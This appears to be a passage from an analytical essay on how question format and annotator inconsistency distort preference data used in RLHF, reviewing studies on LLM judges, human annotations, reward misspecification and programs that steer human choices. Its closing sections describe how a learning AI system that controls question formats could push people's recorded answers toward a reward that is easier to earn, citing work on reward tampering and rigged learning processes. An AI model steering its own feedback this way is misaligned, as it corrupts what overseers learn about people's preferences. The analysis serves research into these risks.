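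Ties were also common in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), which tested 12 judges on 5,000 prompts. At least one in five ratings differed from the judge's most frequent score for the same response. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B gave a strictly higher score to the response that GPT-4 preferred in a comparison 50.1% of the time, and another judge did so 16.9% of the time. Guessing without ties would give 50%, so the second judge must have given many pairs equal scores. Both figures also mix the effect of changing the format with the effect of changing the judge.

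*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues, more reassuringly, that judges contradict themselves mostly on pairs of nearly equal quality, and that these pairs matter least for recovering the overall ranking. Bansal and colleagues likewise found that pairs with conflicting feedback were closer in quality. The argument works well for ranking twenty chatbots but less well for training, because a language model that already writes decent responses produces mostly close pairs, and the optimiser acts on small differences in score.

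The defence would be stronger if judges' mistakes behaved like the random noise in the Bradley-Terry model. Then contradictions should become rarer as a list grows, since most items in a long list are far apart. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) tested this by having three language models compare cases from homelessness datasets, where a ranking is meant to decide who gets help first. The rate of inconsistency stayed roughly constant regardless of the number of cases.

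That finding concerns contradictions within a single format, as do the two checks in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025). One measures how much a judge's verdict changes when the two responses swap places, and the other measures how many verdicts would have to change to make the ranking consistent. A judge could pass both checks and still rank the responses differently when it scores them one at a time, much as people's values for the bets were consistent within each method but not between them.

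### Two datasets of human scores

In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) ask whether annotators' answers reflect preferences at all. They searched two public datasets for people who had given very different scores to the same item or to nearly identical ones.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recorded 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the person scored every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored each score as a number from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. Kirk and colleagues preferred scores to comparisons partly because one can convert ratings into rankings but not the reverse. But treating a converted ranking as the one a person would have given directly assumes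 procedure invariance. Their data give some reason for caution. Participants said in a survey how much they valued qualities such as factual accuracy, and later how much the same qualities had mattered in a real conversation. The two sets of answers correlated only weakly, though the topics and the models may explain part of that.

In the other dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. A language model wrote the prompts at 11 intended levels of harm, and Li and colleagues chose 64% of them from the middle three levels because they expected people to disagree about those.

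Ghafouri and colleagues searched for similar prompts using a standard measure of textual similarity, on which 1 means identical. They set the threshold at 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where nobody had rated the same prompt twice. They counted an inconsistency when one annotator's scores for two similar prompts differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM they found 136 inconsistencies, about 20% of the similar pairs, with an average gap of 34 points. In PluriHarms, 91 of the 100 annotators had at least one inconsistency.

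The PRISM count is too high because in 71 of the 136 cases, the person had scored a different reply or a different prompt. Someone can consistently like one answer to a question more than another. An appendix reports a rate of 55% at the same threshold, from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs that probably contains many more cases of different replies to the same prompt.

Ghafouri and colleagues had 44 pairs after requiring the same prompt, reply and model. They selected only pairs whose scores differed by at least 15 points, so the 44 can't show how often people score consistently. The pairs also overlap. One annotator scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as 10, 50 and 100, which could account for three of them. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the pairs into four kinds.

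| Classification | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the annotator has no real opinion | 25 | The greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact, such as a misread reply | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a remark about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 |

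The researchers assigned these labels using their own judgement, and their criteria explain part of the pattern. They classed all 18 inconsistencies on generic content as non-attitudes, but one of their criteria for a non-attitude was that the content gave no plausible basis for a preference, and greetings were their main example. The scores may also have depended on which replies appeared together. PRISM participants often scored several replies at once, and a bland greeting may look better next to a broken reply than next to a charming one. In that case, the inconsistency would be an effect of joint evaluation, and the annotator might still have an opinion about greetings.

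Ghafouri and colleagues used the PluriHarms data to test whether wording affects judgements. For three pairs of prompts that they regarded as making the same request, 16.7% of judgements differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown. These scores are hard to reconcile. They doubt that carelessness explains such cases, since the dataset excluded people who failed attention checks. But there were only seven pairs of prompts, and a single researcher decided which ones were equivalent. A follow-up survey had only 15 participants, of whom about two gave clearly inconsistent scores.

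### The 18.6% of labels that flip

The most practical claim in the paper is that removing inconsistent annotators changes which prompts a safety dataset labels harmful. For this claim, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure of inconsistency. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation in random sets of prompts that the same person had rated. People below the median on this ratio rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than people above it, and the correlation between the ratio and average harm rating was −0.65.

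To see how this affects labels, they repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and labeled the prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. They report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators flips the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. But in their appendix, using only the more consistent half of the annotators changed 17 of the 150 labels, or 11.3%, and using only the less consistent half changed 11. Together these make 28 changes, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure seems to combine both experiments.

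Even the 11.3% figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. Li and colleagues had filled the dataset with borderline prompts, so any new selection of annotators could move some of them across the threshold. Recomputing the labels from a random half of the annotators would show how many flip by chance, but the paper does not report that test.

A ceiling effect may also explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. Suppose five prompts on one theme run from mild to severe. A strict rater gives them 80, 95, 100, 100 and 100, with a variance of 60. A lenient rater gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, with a variance of 800. If both have a variance of 800 across prompts in general, their ratios are 0.075 and 1. The lenient rater looks far less consistent, although she has separated the prompts more carefully, while the strict rater has given the three most severe prompts the same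 maximum score. Removing people like her would push the labels towards "harmful" without making them more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators improves a reward model. Until someone trains one to find out, their evidence supports measuring consistency more than discarding data.

None of the paper's tests compares a choice with a rating, a price or a matching answer, so they don't show how often annotators' rankings reverse when the format changes.

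### Errors in the model of the person

If a reward model misrepresents how people produce their answers, it matters how large the resulting error is and whether anyone could detect it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that we cannot distinguish what a person wants from how well she pursues it using her behaviour alone. The same actions fit someone who perfectly maximises a reward and someone who perfectly minimises its opposite. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because an absurd explanation can be as simple as a sensible one.

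The result is about irrational behaviour in general, but it applies directly to question format. If d is again the underlying gap in favour of the H bet, c the push that choosing gives the H bet and p the push that pricing gives the L bet, the two fitted gaps give

d + c = 1.05 and d − p = −0.66

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the pushes add up to 1.71, but the equations do not determine d, even with unlimited data in both formats. If pricing causes all the distortion, d is 1.05 and people really prefer the H bet. If choosing causes all of it, d is −0.66 and they prefer the L bet. If each causes half, d is 0.19.

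*Position*, a 2026 conference paper on pooled feedback, describes a related problem with groups of people. When subgroups hold conflicting preferences, no number of pooled comparisons can reveal both the sizes of the groups and what each one prefers. In a pooled dataset, this disagreement between people can look like disagreement between question formats. A 54% share for the H bet might come from one population answering two kinds of question or from two populations with different tastes.

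Models of human behaviour are always imperfect, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how their errors affect inferred rewards in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They found that small biases in behaviour can, in the worst case, produce arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. This second finding is reassuring when the model is nearly right, but the model is far off for the bets. A fit to the equal mix predicts that the H bet will win 54% of the time, which is 20 points too low for choices and 20 points too high for prices.

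The query format itself can cause modelling errors. The Bradley-Terry model and its extensions to longer lists assume the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that adding a third option does not change the relative odds of the first two. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, argue that this assumption can lead to rewarding responses that people do not prefer and that it hinders new query formats. For example, if half of all users want a short answer and half want a long one, they split evenly when shown one of each, so the fitted reward gap is zero. If they are shown one short answer and two nearly identical long ones, the short answer still gets half the votes but each long one gets a quarter. The model then gives the short answer a lead of ln 2, or about 0.7, even though users' preferences have not changed.

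Annotators' assumptions can also matter. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* reports a human study in which people's beliefs about an AI agent's capabilities changed which behaviour they preferred, and simple interventions changed those beliefs. A person might prefer a cautious route for a clumsy robot and a fast one for a skilful robot, even if her values stay the same. The problem here is a misspecified model of the person rather than a format effect, because her assumptions about the agent change while the question stays the same.

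### Failures that have nothing to do with the question

Learned rewards can fail even when the answers behind them are sound. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied rewards learned from preferences in simple simulated tasks. Researchers usually judge such a reward by the agent that trained alongside it. McKinney and colleagues instead used the finished reward to train new agents from scratch, and it sometimes failed to produce the intended behaviour. The design of the reward model and the examples of behaviour in the data could affect how badly it failed.

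*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a failure that better questions would not have prevented, because the reward functions were trained with access to the true reward and without human answers. In one small grid world, the learned function closely matched the true reward on the training examples but relied on the wrong feature. In a changed version of the world, it would have sent the agent towards an object that destroyed the goal, for a true reward of zero.

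Optimisation can exploit an error from any of these sources. The AI Accelerator Institute describes one such process, from a 2026 paper by Dongyoon Hahm, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Kimin Lee. A language model writes responses in which the better ones also carry a bias, such as a favoured keyword or sexist framing. Annotators pick the better responses, the reward model learns to score the quality and the bias together, and reinforcement learning then strengthens both. A format effect could spread in the same way. If side-by-side comparison led annotators to favour a feature they would not value in a response seen alone, the language model would learn to produce more of it, even though users would read its responses one at a time.

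### Whether a better noise model is enough

Engineers can reasonably answer much of this by modeling people's mistakes more accurately. The standard formula assumes that these mistakes are random, but a model can also account for systematic ones. Ghafouri and colleagues say they are sympathetic to this approach. Format effects are systematic, which supports it, because predictable distortions are easier to correct than unpredictable ones.

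The best support comes from *Human irrationality* (2021), which simulated people with various known biases and tried to recover their rewards. The usual assumption was Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose an option more often the more reward it brings. (With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.) When the simulated person was short-sighted, like a driver who plans only a moment ahead, that assumption led to very poor estimates. But in many cases, assuming the right type of bias gave much better estimates, even with the wrong value for its strength. Assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness also gave better estimates than assuming none.

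An engineer who knew roughly how pricing inflates the value of an L bet could add a term for format to the reward model, and could probably do much better than one who pooled the answers. She would need to have recorded the format of every question and asked about some of the same options in more than one format. A dataset of pairwise choices doesn't allow this because it has only one format.

With such a term, she could predict that people will choose the H bet 74% of the time and price it higher 34% of the time. She still could not determine which reward to optimise, because she would have two equations and three unknowns. The simulations in *Human irrationality* avoided this problem because the researchers wrote the true reward themselves and could check every estimate against it.

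Outside information can sometimes help decide which answer to trust. *RLHS* (2026) showed evaluators a plausible simulated outcome of an AI system's advice on shopping, restaurants or online courses before asking for feedback. Systems trained on this later feedback did better than systems trained with ordinary RLHF. There is good reason to trust the later answer, since a person who has seen how a purchase turned out knows more than one who has only heard the sales advice. The road programmes have no such outcome to wait for. The ministry would still have to decide which answer should set the price of a life, even if a model perfectly predicted both what the public would choose and what it would write in the blank.

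## Evidence that question design can shift recorded preferences

A transport ministry can record a much higher price for a life by asking the public to choose between two road programmes than by asking them to fill in a missing cost. The question may have changed how much people care about road deaths, or only how they arrived at an answer, and the gap doesn't show which. In other cases, a designer changes only what goes into the dataset.

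### Values, answers and records

A question changes what a person values if she wants different things afterwards. The question about plans to buy a computer, which was followed by more purchases, may have had this effect. To test for such a change, researchers can randomly assign people one of two questions, wait a few weeks, and then observe them all making the same real decision. Behaviour is better evidence than a second survey, in which people may repeat their first answer just because they remember it.

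A question can also change how she turns her values into an answer without changing the values themselves. The ministry's choice question probably does this by letting people avoid the trade-off. Researchers can check by asking both groups the same follow-up question, in the same words, soon after the first. If the groups now agree, the earlier gap came from the two formats. If they still disagree, either their values have changed or they are staying consistent with their first answers. The delayed test can help distinguish these two explanations. The distinction between changing someone's values and changing only their answer is less sharp for someone who began with only a range in mind.

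Recorded preferences can change even when everyone gives the same answers. Suppose 100 people compare two AI responses, and 20 prefer the first, 10 prefer the second and 70 can't tell. If an engineer discards the 70, the first response wins two thirds of the remaining comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a lead of 0.69. If she counts each of the 70 as half a win for each response, the first wins 55% and leads by 0.20. Researchers can check for this effect by keeping the raw answers and processing them both ways, since any difference must come from the processing.

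Recorded answers can also change by accident. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) had 46 participants, and a language model rewrote three people's answers before the researchers received them. One of the three had dictated the answers and another had sent in summaries. Excluding all three did not change the study's conclusions, but nobody could have detected the rewriting from the final text alone.

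Leaving out a neutral option is a borderline case because it forces indifferent respondents to find some way to pick, as well as altering the record. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 language models pick one of two options or answer "equal preference" or "depends". When the models stated their preferences, between 48.2% and 100% of their answers were neutral, depending on the model. A form with only two options would have recorded a preference every time. The study left the neutral answers out of its rankings because they would have produced too many ties. The respondents were not people, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often annotators would choose a neutral answer.

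### Two ways to judge a delivery route

Every RLHF algorithm assumes some rule by which people turn their values into preferences. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to follow the assumed rule when answering, without changing their values. Other researchers have tried to improve the rule so that it describes people better.

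Participants saw pairs of short paths, mostly three moves long, that a delivery vehicle took on a grid, and said which path in each pair was better. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and either event ended the trip. Each move onto plain road lost one point, and each move onto brick lost two. A coin added a point and a roadblock took one away.

One way to judge a path is by its partial return, which is the total reward along it. Most RLHF research assumes that people do this. Another is by its regret, which measures how much the path falls short of the best possible driving:

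regret = best total possible from the start − (reward along the path + best total possible from where it ends)

Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from its destination on plain road. One path goes three cells towards the destination. The other crosses a coin on the first move but goes three cells away from the destination, after which the vehicle has to come back the same way.

| | Towards the destination | Away, over a coin |
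|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 | −2 |
| Best total possible from the start | 46 | 46 |
| Best total still possible, including the path | 46 | 42 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

The path over the coin has the better partial return, and the path towards the destination has the lower regret. Under the logistic formula, someone who judges by partial return picks the path towards the destination 27% of the time, and someone who judges by regret picks it 98% of the time. Both people want the same things, but the first counts only what has happened so far, while the second also considers where the path leads.

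When chance plays a part, a third measure, the change in expected return, differs from regret because it reflects how well things turned out, while regret reflects only how good the decisions were. A driver who takes a foolish gamble and wins does well on the change in expected return but badly on regret. On a grid without chance, the two measures always agree.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught all participants the point values before asking for any preferences. This let them check each answer against a known reward, which is impossible in ordinary RLHF. But the experiment therefore held values fixed mostly by instruction, with participants applying a scoring system they had just learned. The results are good evidence about how people turn values into answers, but almost no evidence about whether a question can change values they already held.

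### Displayed figures, training and a reworded question

In the first intervention, one group saw the partial return of each path next to it, another saw its regret, and a control group saw neither. All three groups answered the same question, "Which shows better behavior?", and nobody told them to use the figures. A developer couldn't show people these figures in practice, because calculating them requires the reward the developer is trying to learn.

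In the second intervention, the researchers trained people to apply one of the rules. Participants practised calculating either the "score so far" (partial return) or the "biggest possible final score", which ranks paths from the same start in the same order as regret does. They then judged practice pairs and received corrections. The training also included warnings, such as not to pick a path because the van looked likely to score well later. Finally, participants judged 50 pairs without feedback. One trained group had to say which path had the highest score so far, and the other which had the highest "biggest possible final score", whereas the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The effect of the training therefore includes the effect of asking directly about the score participants had learned to calculate.

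The third intervention changed only the question:

- **Control:** "Which path do you prefer?"
- **Aimed at partial return:** "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- **Aimed at regret:** "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

In one of two follow-up experiments, people trained on the delivery game and then judged paths in a space game with a different map and different point values. The other experiment added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place. It kept the wording aimed at regret and introduced a second wording, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", aimed at the change in expected return.

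The table shows how often people's answers matched the rule that the intervention was meant to promote. The last column compares the rewards learned from each group's answers. To judge these rewards, the researchers split the answers into training sets of equal size, learned a reward from each set, and counted how often the resulting driving was close to perfect.

| Intervention | Target rule | People (steered, control) | Match in control group | Match in steered group | Learned reward |
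|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed figures | Partial return | 39, 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Displayed figures | Regret | 43, 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10, 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10, 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10, 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10, 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
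| New question | Partial return | 9, 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| New question | Regret | 9, 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |
| New question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10, 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | Better |
| New question, with tunnels | Regret | 10, 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

Displaying the figures had a large effect, considering that participants were free to ignore them. Training worked about as well within the same game. Rewording the question clearly had the intended effect only for partial return, where it raised the share of matching answers by about ten percentage points. With the question about decision-making, the share of answers matching regret fell slightly in both versions of the game, although the paper's summary lists a slight improvement. In the version with tunnels, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" moved answers significantly towards regret, which was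 not its target.

Regret training did not carry over to the space game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, because people trained on regret found it harder to focus and felt less able to work out the right figure than people trained on partial return. They also note that people tend to judge by regret even without training, which left less room for improvement. The untrained group in the space game matched the regret rule 72.9% of the time.

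Training people on partial return brought their answers closer to the rule but made the learned reward worse. Most of the paths had three moves. If two paths are equally long, adding the same amount to the reward for every move raises both totals equally, so the formula predicts the same preferences. The algorithm then can't determine whether driving loses or earns points, and if the learned reward gives points for driving, the best plan may be to drive forever. Even answers that fit the assumed rule perfectly can therefore leave the reward undetermined if the questions compare the wrong options. When the researchers added 50 simulated answers about paths of different lengths, the results improved.

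The gains in the last column need some caution. The researchers judged them by eye from graphs, and one gain appeared where regret training had not changed the answers at all, so a better match with the rule can't fully explain it. The groups in the later experiments were also very small. The statistical tests treated several hundred answers from nine or ten people as independent observations, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

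The experimenters' decisions about which answers to keep also affected the recorded preferences. In the first rewording experiment, they removed 33 of 60 participants, either for failing a comprehension test or for ever preferring a path that hit a sheep to one that did not. The second criterion, which depends on the preferences themselves, is a sensible check when everybody has learned that hitting a sheep loses 50 points, but a developer who removed annotators for giving "wrong" preferences would be deciding the result. The researchers also dropped every "can't tell" answer, but these made up only 16 of 450 answers in the rewording experiment's control group, so they can't have mattered much here.

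### The same tool with a different target

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues want to make learned rewards more accurate by influencing how people state their preferences. If an algorithm will treat every answer as a judgement of partial return, it makes sense to ask people about partial return. Strictly speaking, the reworded questions don't violate procedure invariance, because "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and "Which path do you prefer?" have different meanings, and a person can answer both accurately while picking different paths.

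An algorithm can learn the wrong reward when it treats answers to one of these questions as answers to the other. Suppose a designer wants the recorded preferences to favour coins over prompt deliveries. She asks which path has better immediate outcomes, and more people choose the path that collects a coin but leads away from the destination. She then gives their answers to an algorithm that assumes people judge by regret. Under that assumption, the answers imply that driving away was the better decision, and the algorithm can fit them by assigning coins a much higher reward than people do. The designer can produce this result without lying to the participants or changing their values.

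Rewording a question is therefore a correction if the algorithm treats the answers as replies to the question people saw, and a distortion otherwise. The distortion doesn't always do damage. When the researchers interpreted answers from people trained on regret as judgements of partial return, the learned rewards still produced good driving. But that result came from a mathematical property of this particular pair of rules, and a developer can't count on it with others.

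The trained participants also rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 for never to 7 for always. Those trained on regret gave it 6.3 on average, and those trained on partial return gave it 4.2. In the space game, the partial return group rated its rule 4.8, yet followed it in 86.3% of choices. So people will apply a rule they agree with only some of the time if they have been taught it and the question calls for it. Someone who saw only these choices would conclude that the participants cared little about where the vehicle ended up.

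These interventions are still some way from an AI system steering its own data, because they promoted a way of judging paths rather than a particular outcome. People also had to find the right wording, which proved difficult. The researchers proposed wordings, shortlisted three for each rule and held a ranked-choice vote, yet the winning question for regret had no detectable effect. But a system with access to thousands of annotators could try hundreds of wordings and keep the ones that worked.

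### Programs that learned to steer choices

Computer programs have learned to steer people's choices in simple games. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) first trained a neural network on records of people playing a game, so that it could predict what a person would do next. They then used this network as a simulated person and trained a second program, by reinforcement learning, to push it towards a chosen behaviour. The second program played against real people only after this training, which would otherwise have required a huge number of human trials.

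In the first game, people chose between a left and a right square 100 times and learned after each choice whether they had won. A program secretly set in advance which squares would win on each turn, and its task was to make people prefer one square, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 wins to each square, so it couldn't give the target more wins. The 157 participants picked the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no reason to prefer either square.

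The program did this mainly by timing the wins. It placed wins on the target square when the person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's wins when the person was unlikely to see them. Some simulated players tended to return to the target after a disappointing turn on the other square, so the program put a win on the other square just after they left it.

A second game asked people to press a key for common shapes and hold back for rare ones. The program could only rearrange the shapes and received no information about how each person was doing. People made an average of 11.7 errors with the program's order and 9.5 with a random order. In a third game, people invested money with a partner, played by the program, that could return any amount. One version of the program, trained to earn as much as possible, first repaid generously to build trust and then repaid less. It earned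 more than a partner that repaid at random. Another version, trained for fairness, narrowed the gap between the two players' earnings.

The two-square game came from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. They invited researchers to submit schedules of wins to test whether mathematical models of choice could steer people better than general psychological principles. Entrants in the static track fixed the whole schedule beforehand, while those in the dynamic track used a program that could respond to each choice. Dan and Loewenstein first tried the idea on simulated players, who chose the target 55% of the time under a simple schedule with the target's wins at the start and the other side's at the end. A static schedule built on the correct model of the player reached 64%, and a dynamic one reached 70%. With the wrong model,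 the static schedule fell to 53% and the dynamic one to 52%.

The top result with human players was similar. In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe their winning program. The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people, each paired with a single schedule or program. People paired with the winning program chose the target 69.8% of the time, again against a baseline of 50%, which is a large effect of 1.16 standard deviations.

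Shani-Narkiss and colleagues wrote the winning program by hand, based on the idea that people like patterns, rather than training it on data. At first, every second click on the target won, then every third, and so on up to every fifth. If a player tried the other side, the pattern paused until she came back. The program mostly placed wins on the other side when the player had settled on the target, or near the end of the game. This left players with fewer wins. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly won 28 times on average, and the rest won 24.6 times.

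These results may not carry over to the choice of a question format. The programs controlled what people won, so a player who had seen the target pay more often had some reason to favour it. Her belief about which side paid changed, but her wish for money stayed the same, and so, presumably, did the way she acted on it. Someone deciding whether to ask for a price or a choice has no such control over what the respondent experiences. The programs also had 100 turns to influence each player, and most of them adjusted to her replies, whereas an annotator may see a question only once.

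In other respects, a question designer has an easier job. The competition required entrants to treat both sides equally, but no such rule limits someone choosing a question format. In the 1990 experiments on bets, changing the format moved the share of answers favouring the H bet by 40 points without any adaptive program. That is twice the shift in the two-square game, although the pairs of bets were chosen to produce reversals. Preferences over road programmes also lack the game's natural baseline, where equal numbers of wins give no reason to prefer either square.

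The strongest parallel is the method Dezfouli and colleagues used, which required a model of how people respond, a target response, and a way to search for inputs that produce it. A system could use the same method with a list of question formats in place of the schedule of wins. How well it worked would depend on the model. When Dezfouli and colleagues took a program trained against a standard learning algorithm and ran it on their simulated human, the simulated human chose the target only 58% of the time. Format effects on bets are well documented, but effects on judgements of AI responses are much less predictable, so a system would probably have to learn them by trial and error.

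There is also reason to doubt that steering works as well outside a laboratory. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of nudges, which are small changes in how an option appears, such as making it the default. The average effect was 0.04 standard deviations, close to zero, after correction for journals' tendency to publish successes. A program that controls every outcome in a game has far more power than a nudge such as a poster in a canteen. An annotation interface falls between the two because it controls everything the annotator sees about the task but usually can't reward her for one answer over another.

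### When a language model writes the questions

Language models already interview people about their preferences. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) introduced generative active task elicitation, in which a model asks a user questions and a separate prompt to the same model turns the conversation into predictions. The researchers gave GPT-4 a description of the subject and the conversation so far, and instructed it to write an informative but easy next question.

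The researchers used GPT-4 to generate three kinds of question. In one version, participants judged invented examples, such as whether they would want to read an article about fusion cooking. In another, they answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether they enjoyed articles about health. In the third, they answered open questions, such as what hobbies they had and why they liked them. For comparison, other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences or, for the articles only, judged examples from an existing collection.

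Each of the 388 participants spent five minutes on one method and one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept as valid. They then answered new yes-or-no questions on the subject, and GPT-4 predicted their answers from the conversation. Li and colleagues report that the interviews often gave better predictions than the other methods and took no more mental effort. Participants also said that the questions raised considerations they had not thought of.

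That last result is welcome if the aim is to help people think, but it also raises the possibility that the interview changes the preference it is supposed to measure. Formally, Li and colleagues describe a user's preferences as a fixed function f, which the model must approximate closely with little effort from the user. But if a question about stealing bread makes someone consider the baker's livelihood for the first time, her later answers may come from a new function formed during the interview.

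The test can't easily reveal whether the interview changed participants' judgments, because they answered the new questions after it. Suppose the interviewer asks mostly about hunger, and the person starts to judge every case by how hungry the thief is. The model has just read that conversation, so it predicts her answers well. An interviewer could therefore score highly by making people more predictable, even if it learned little about what they had thought before. Nothing suggests that GPT-4 did so in this experiment. To check, researchers could interview some people about hunger and others about property, and see whether the two groups then judge the same cases differently.

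*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* offers some indirect evidence against a strong effect of this kind. Participants were interviewed for an hour by a language model, with follow-up questions that were either fixed or adapted to their answers, and then made a series of decisions involving their values. A model that read the transcript predicted these decisions no better than a model that knew nothing about the person, and no better than guessing the majority choice. The transcripts did help identify people's results on a personality test. If the interviews had pushed people towards the views they expressed, one would expect the transcripts to predict their later decisions at least a little.

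That inference is weak. For most of the wrong predictions, the researchers found nothing in the transcript that bore on the options, so the interviews may never have covered the relevant views. Everyone was also interviewed before making the decisions, and the researchers acknowledge that this order may have primed participants' answers. We can't tell whether it did without a group that decided first or had no interview. The results may differ from Li and colleagues' simply because the interviews covered different subjects. Li and colleagues' interviews lasted only five minutes but stayed on the subject of the test.

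None of these experiments measured whether an interview by a language model changes the preferences people state, or let a system choose the format of its questions to steer a learned reward. Li and colleagues fixed the kind of question for each participant, and GPT-4 only filled in the content. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that the wording of a question affected a learned reward, but they chose the wording themselves. Dezfouli and colleagues used a program to steer people, but it did so by adjusting their winnings, and no algorithm then learned a reward from the results.

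One experiment could combine these parts. Researchers would give a system several question formats, a way to predict how people respond to each, and a target ranking. They would randomly assign people to either the system's questions or a fixed mix of formats, then compare the rewards learned from the two groups. Keeping every raw answer would let them rule out effects of processing, and asking everyone the same questions a few weeks later would help show whether the system had changed what people wanted or only what they said.

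## When a learning system gains by choosing its questions

An AI system could influence the record of what people prefer even if nobody gave it a ranking to aim for. It would only need to receive more reward after some of people's answers than after others.

1. People's answers shift in a predictable direction when the question format changes.
2. The learner treats answers from every format as evidence about the same reward.
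3. The system controls which format people get.
4. Some answers leave the system with a reward that is easier to earn.
5. Its training or planning favours actions that raise the reward it ends up earning.

If all five hold, optimisation will push the system towards the formats that produce the easy reward. This can happen even if the system has no goal of misleading anyone and records only answers that people really gave.

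Format effects are large for bets and public programmes, and their direction is known. The evidence is weaker for AI responses, where Bansal and colleagues found reversals with no clear direction. A system that asked only about AI responses might have little to exploit, although one consistent format effect in the questions it asks would be enough.

The assumption that formats are interchangeable is common even in work that mixes them on purpose. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) describes an algorithm for picking the best few items from a large pool, such as job applicants or language models. It can request either a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one item or a comparison of two. The two kinds of answer may differ in accuracy and cost, but the algorithm treats both as evidence of one hidden utility per item.

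### Who controls the format

In many pipelines the system cannot influence the format of the questions. In standard RLHF, developers collect the comparisons before they optimise the language model, so the model cannot change the questions during optimisation. Even when developers repeat the cycle with newer responses, the model affects what annotators read but not the kind of answer they give. People also chose the wordings in the experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues.

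This is a good objection, and it probably applies to most RLHF so far. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues make a similar distinction in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). A system can interfere with its reward when it acts in the same environment that produces the reward, most clearly when it learns during use. They expect many of their results to apply in some form to systems that learn from data gathered beforehand, but they leave the details to later work.

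Researchers have nevertheless designed systems that choose the format. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) suggests that a robot should request whichever type of feedback it expects to be most informative, and tests the idea with demonstrations and comparisons in small grid worlds. Goldberger and Rudi's algorithm tends to begin with ratings, which quickly separate good items from bad ones, and then switches to comparisons to rank the best ones.

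*Designing Customer Feedback for Subscription Boxes* (Hu, Ahn and Jasin, 2026) gives a formula for choosing how many products each customer rates and how fine the rating scale should be. In its calibration, an answer on a five-point scale carries about 1.7 times as much information as a like or dislike. For questionnaires of equal length, the finer scale is therefore better unless it reduces the completion rate by more than about 40%. The company fixes the questionnaire before any answers arrive, so it can't adjust the format in response to them. A system could still steer by picking a format in advance for the answers it expects, but Hu and colleagues avoid this by ranking formats on how much information they provide.

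Some products also learn from their users almost continuously. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes Composer, the AI model in the coding tool Cursor. The developers train it on users' reactions and can release a new version as often as every five hours. Composer also decides when to ask a user a question, so the objection about fixed data doesn't apply to it.

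### Rigging a learning process

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, worked out when a system that learns its reward while acting can push the result in one direction. They define a learning process, ρ, as a rule that gives the probability of each reward function R for any complete history h of the system's actions and observations:

P(R | h, ρ)

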